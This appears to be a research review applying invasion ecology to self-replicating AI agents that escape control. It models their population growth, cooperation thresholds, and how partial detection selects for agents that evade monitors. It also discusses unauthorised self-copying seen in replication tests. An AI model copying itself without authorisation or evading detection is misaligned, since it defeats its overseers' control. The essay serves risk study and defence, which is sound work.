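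The two sides disagree about how reassuring this is. Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public, so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions spread. Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who produced many kinds of dog and did not converge on a dangerous one. His answer works for traits on which users' tastes differ, but less well for traits that help a model get copied whatever its users want, such as the ability to run on cheap hardware.

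Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders of AI select for greater cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess computers now play far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run commands on other computers.

Müller and colleagues' stronger objection is that people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so tests can miss rare failures. If 1,000 test runs show no attempt at unauthorised copying, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 attempts in a million deployments.

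It is hard to tell which scenario a given system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no reproducible way to decide when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. They propose adding an evolvability assessment to existing risk management.

### Room to spread, and whether anything is spreading

Many computers are unoccupied, but few are suitable. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have the processors such a model needs. They think finding machines that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Capable models are getting smaller and suitable processors more common, so this limit will probably loosen. Computers are also more like weeded fields than empty land, because their owners can switch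 them off.

None of these works documents an evolving population of AI agents in the wild. Müller and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the self-replication seen so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could open the way to one. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed a takeoff. A small, well-hidden population might go unnoticed, so the lack of reports is good evidence only against a large one.

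Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest existing analogue to replicating AI agents. Some viruses are built to mutate their own code, yet decades of conflict between malware and its opponents have not led to a catastrophe. He expects no catastrophe from escaped agents either, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt them down. The comparison is reasonable, but it is less reassuring about agents that could redesign themselves, because people do most of the redesigning of malware and its defences. Müller and colleagues argue that with stakes this high, regulators should not wait for certainty. Both sides favour strict limits on self-replicating agents.

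### A growth model with two variants

Crawley and Tanaka treat agents as an ecologist treats animals, by comparing additions to a population with losses from it. They count only active systems that can help to add more, so copied files that nobody runs do not count. In each interval of average length τ, every one of the N agents makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile the population loses a share μ of its members, for example because somebody detects them or their computing budget runs out. The population therefore changes according to

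τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

It grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. With κ = 2 and μ = 0.1, the critical value of q is 5%.

The model holds the mix of agents fixed, so it does not describe evolution, but its equation can be applied separately to two variants. Suppose 990 agents succeed in 6% of attempts and ten succeed in 9%. The first group grows by 2% per interval and the second by 8%. The last column of the table shows the result if defenders raise losses to 15% per interval for both groups.

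| Intervals | Slower variant | Faster variant | Faster variant's share | Both variants together if μ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,691 | 546 | 17% | 266 |
| 75 | 4,437 | 4,034 | 48% | 199 |
| 100 | 7,315 | 29,810 | 80% | 250 |

The faster variant's share grows from 1% to about 80% in 100 intervals, even if no one intends it. Its share rises just as fast under the heavier losses, because removing both variants at the same rate does not change their ratio. Under those losses, the total would fall for about 75 intervals, so anyone who counted only the total would think the removals were working. The total would then rise, returning to 1,000 by about interval 153. Raising losses above 18% would make both variants shrink.

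The example assumes that suitable computers never run short. If the easiest targets filled up and each success added only one agent instead of two, the critical value of q would double to 10%, and both variants would decline. The population could therefore stop growing long before it occupied every computer.

The length of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If detection is the only source of losses and each success adds one agent, an attempt that takes an hour allows about 0.3% of agents to be lost in that time, and one success in 350 attempts is enough for growth. If finding a suitable computer takes ten days, half of the agents are lost in that time, and half of the attempts have to succeed. Which figure is closer to reality depends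 on how long it takes to find targets, which nobody has tested at scale.

### A threshold when agents cooperate

Agents that share discoveries may succeed more often in larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka model this by replacing q with p(N), the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>ref</sub>) × (N/N<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

Here p<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate in a tested group of N<sub>ref</sub> agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Setting p(N) equal to the critical value p<sub>crit</sub> = μ/κ gives the population at which additions begin to exceed losses:

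N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub> × ((1 − p<sub>ref</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>crit</sub>))<sup>1/β</sup>

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%, but after enough doublings the group reaches the threshold of about 463 agents. The population shrinks below that number and grows above it, which is a strong Allee effect. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline and could wrongly conclude that any number of them would be safe.

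The exact threshold in the example means little because it depends heavily on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. Those values would put the threshold anywhere between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each fit uses three data points, and the test did not involve adding agents. Coordination may also become harder in large groups. In one version of the model that includes congestion, a population grows only if it has between 761 and 2,610 agents, and if cooperation helps too little, no population grows.

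A few escaped agents would probably fall below the threshold and die out, but a company that runs thousands at once could start above it. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI deployed about 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, whereas its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. They propose "population pacing", which means increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions and measuring at each step how their abilities change.

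Cooperation could also weaken selection for agents that spread better. In the model, a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the whole group, regardless of which agents did the work, so a variant that contributed more would gain no more copies than one that contributed nothing. Selection within the group would favour agents that avoid being shut down, and only competition between groups would favour better contributors.

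### What carries over from invasive species

Australia's cane toads seem to have become more inclined to travel before they became better at it. AI agents may change in the same order, because models already have abilities that they rarely use for replication. Selection could first favor whatever makes an agent use them, which might be a single line in a memory file. If so, the gap between what agents can do and what they attempt is a useful warning sign, and tests that find no spontaneous attempts provide little evidence of how small a change would produce them.

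Selection for spreading may also reduce other abilities, as it did in flour beetles whose front populations grew more slowly. A smaller model fits on more computers but is usually less capable. If a small model can use five times as many machines, it can fail more than twice as often as a large one and still spread faster. Selection for spread therefore does not always favor the more capable model. The analogy is loose, though, because agents might escape a trade-off by changing their software, and animals have no comparable way to change their bodies.

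Chance should make outcomes uneven, as it did among bean beetle populations. In the example with 10% losses, suppose that each success adds exactly two agents. A lineage that starts with one copy of the faster variant then has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even though the variant grows on average. With ten starting copies, the chance of extinction falls below 2%. Several failed escapes would therefore be weak evidence that the next one would fail.

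A variant that spreads from a few early copies would carry along its other features, much as harmless variants surf on a front, so different lineages should acquire different quirks. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead found the same themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance recurring in their evolved texts, largely regardless of the ideology. They suggest that models associate these themes with the spread of ideas. One model did the rewriting in the coding experiments, so its habits could also explain part of the pattern.

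Having few founders would not necessarily prevent agents from adapting. A population descended from one copy would start with no standing variation, like Florida's hydrilla, so it would need new variants or flexible behaviour to adapt. Flexible behaviour may be enough for some time. In the replication tests, the same model handled a different weakness at each step with no change to its weights, which resembles plasticity more than evolution.

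The most relevant lesson is probably that partial removal selects for resistance. Boudry quotes a warning from Müller and colleagues that any attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to evade it, unless the attempt is completely effective. He agrees that escaped agents would be very hard to eradicate for this reason. Suppose there are 10,000 agents with q = 0.06, and a new detection tool cannot detect ten of them. The tool raises losses among the others to 30% per interval, while the ten still lose 10%. After about 35 intervals, only 40 agents remain, and the tool cannot detect half of them.

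The tool still helps a great deal, because the invisible agents would need more than 300 further intervals to rebuild the original population, which gives defenders time to find a second method. Partial removal does harm mainly if defenders treat the fall in numbers as success and stop. The warning that protected agents against infectious text raises the same issue, because once most agents carry it, text that spreads despite it would have an advantage.

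### Sorting without distance

Spatial sorting is the part of the comparison that applies least well to AI agents. It happens among animals because slow ones cannot reach the front. On the internet, an agent can contact a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, so there may be no front where the best spreaders gather. Versions that spread well would still become more common through ordinary selection, because they leave more copies.

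Barriers inside networks could restore something like distance. Companies separate their internal systems from the internet, and some agents can communicate with only a few others. When an idea has to pass through an intermediary, only the versions that survive the first step reach the next group. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, texts that had evolved where every agent could reach every other did poorly when they had to pass through an intermediary.

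Such barriers would slow the spread, but they could also make evolution matter more. Among thale cress populations, evolution made the largest difference to spread where the gaps between pots were widest. A divided network might likewise hold back ordinary agents for a long time, until the few versions that can cross get through, along with their descendants. Defenders would therefore learn more by watching for the first crossings than by counting agents on the occupied side.
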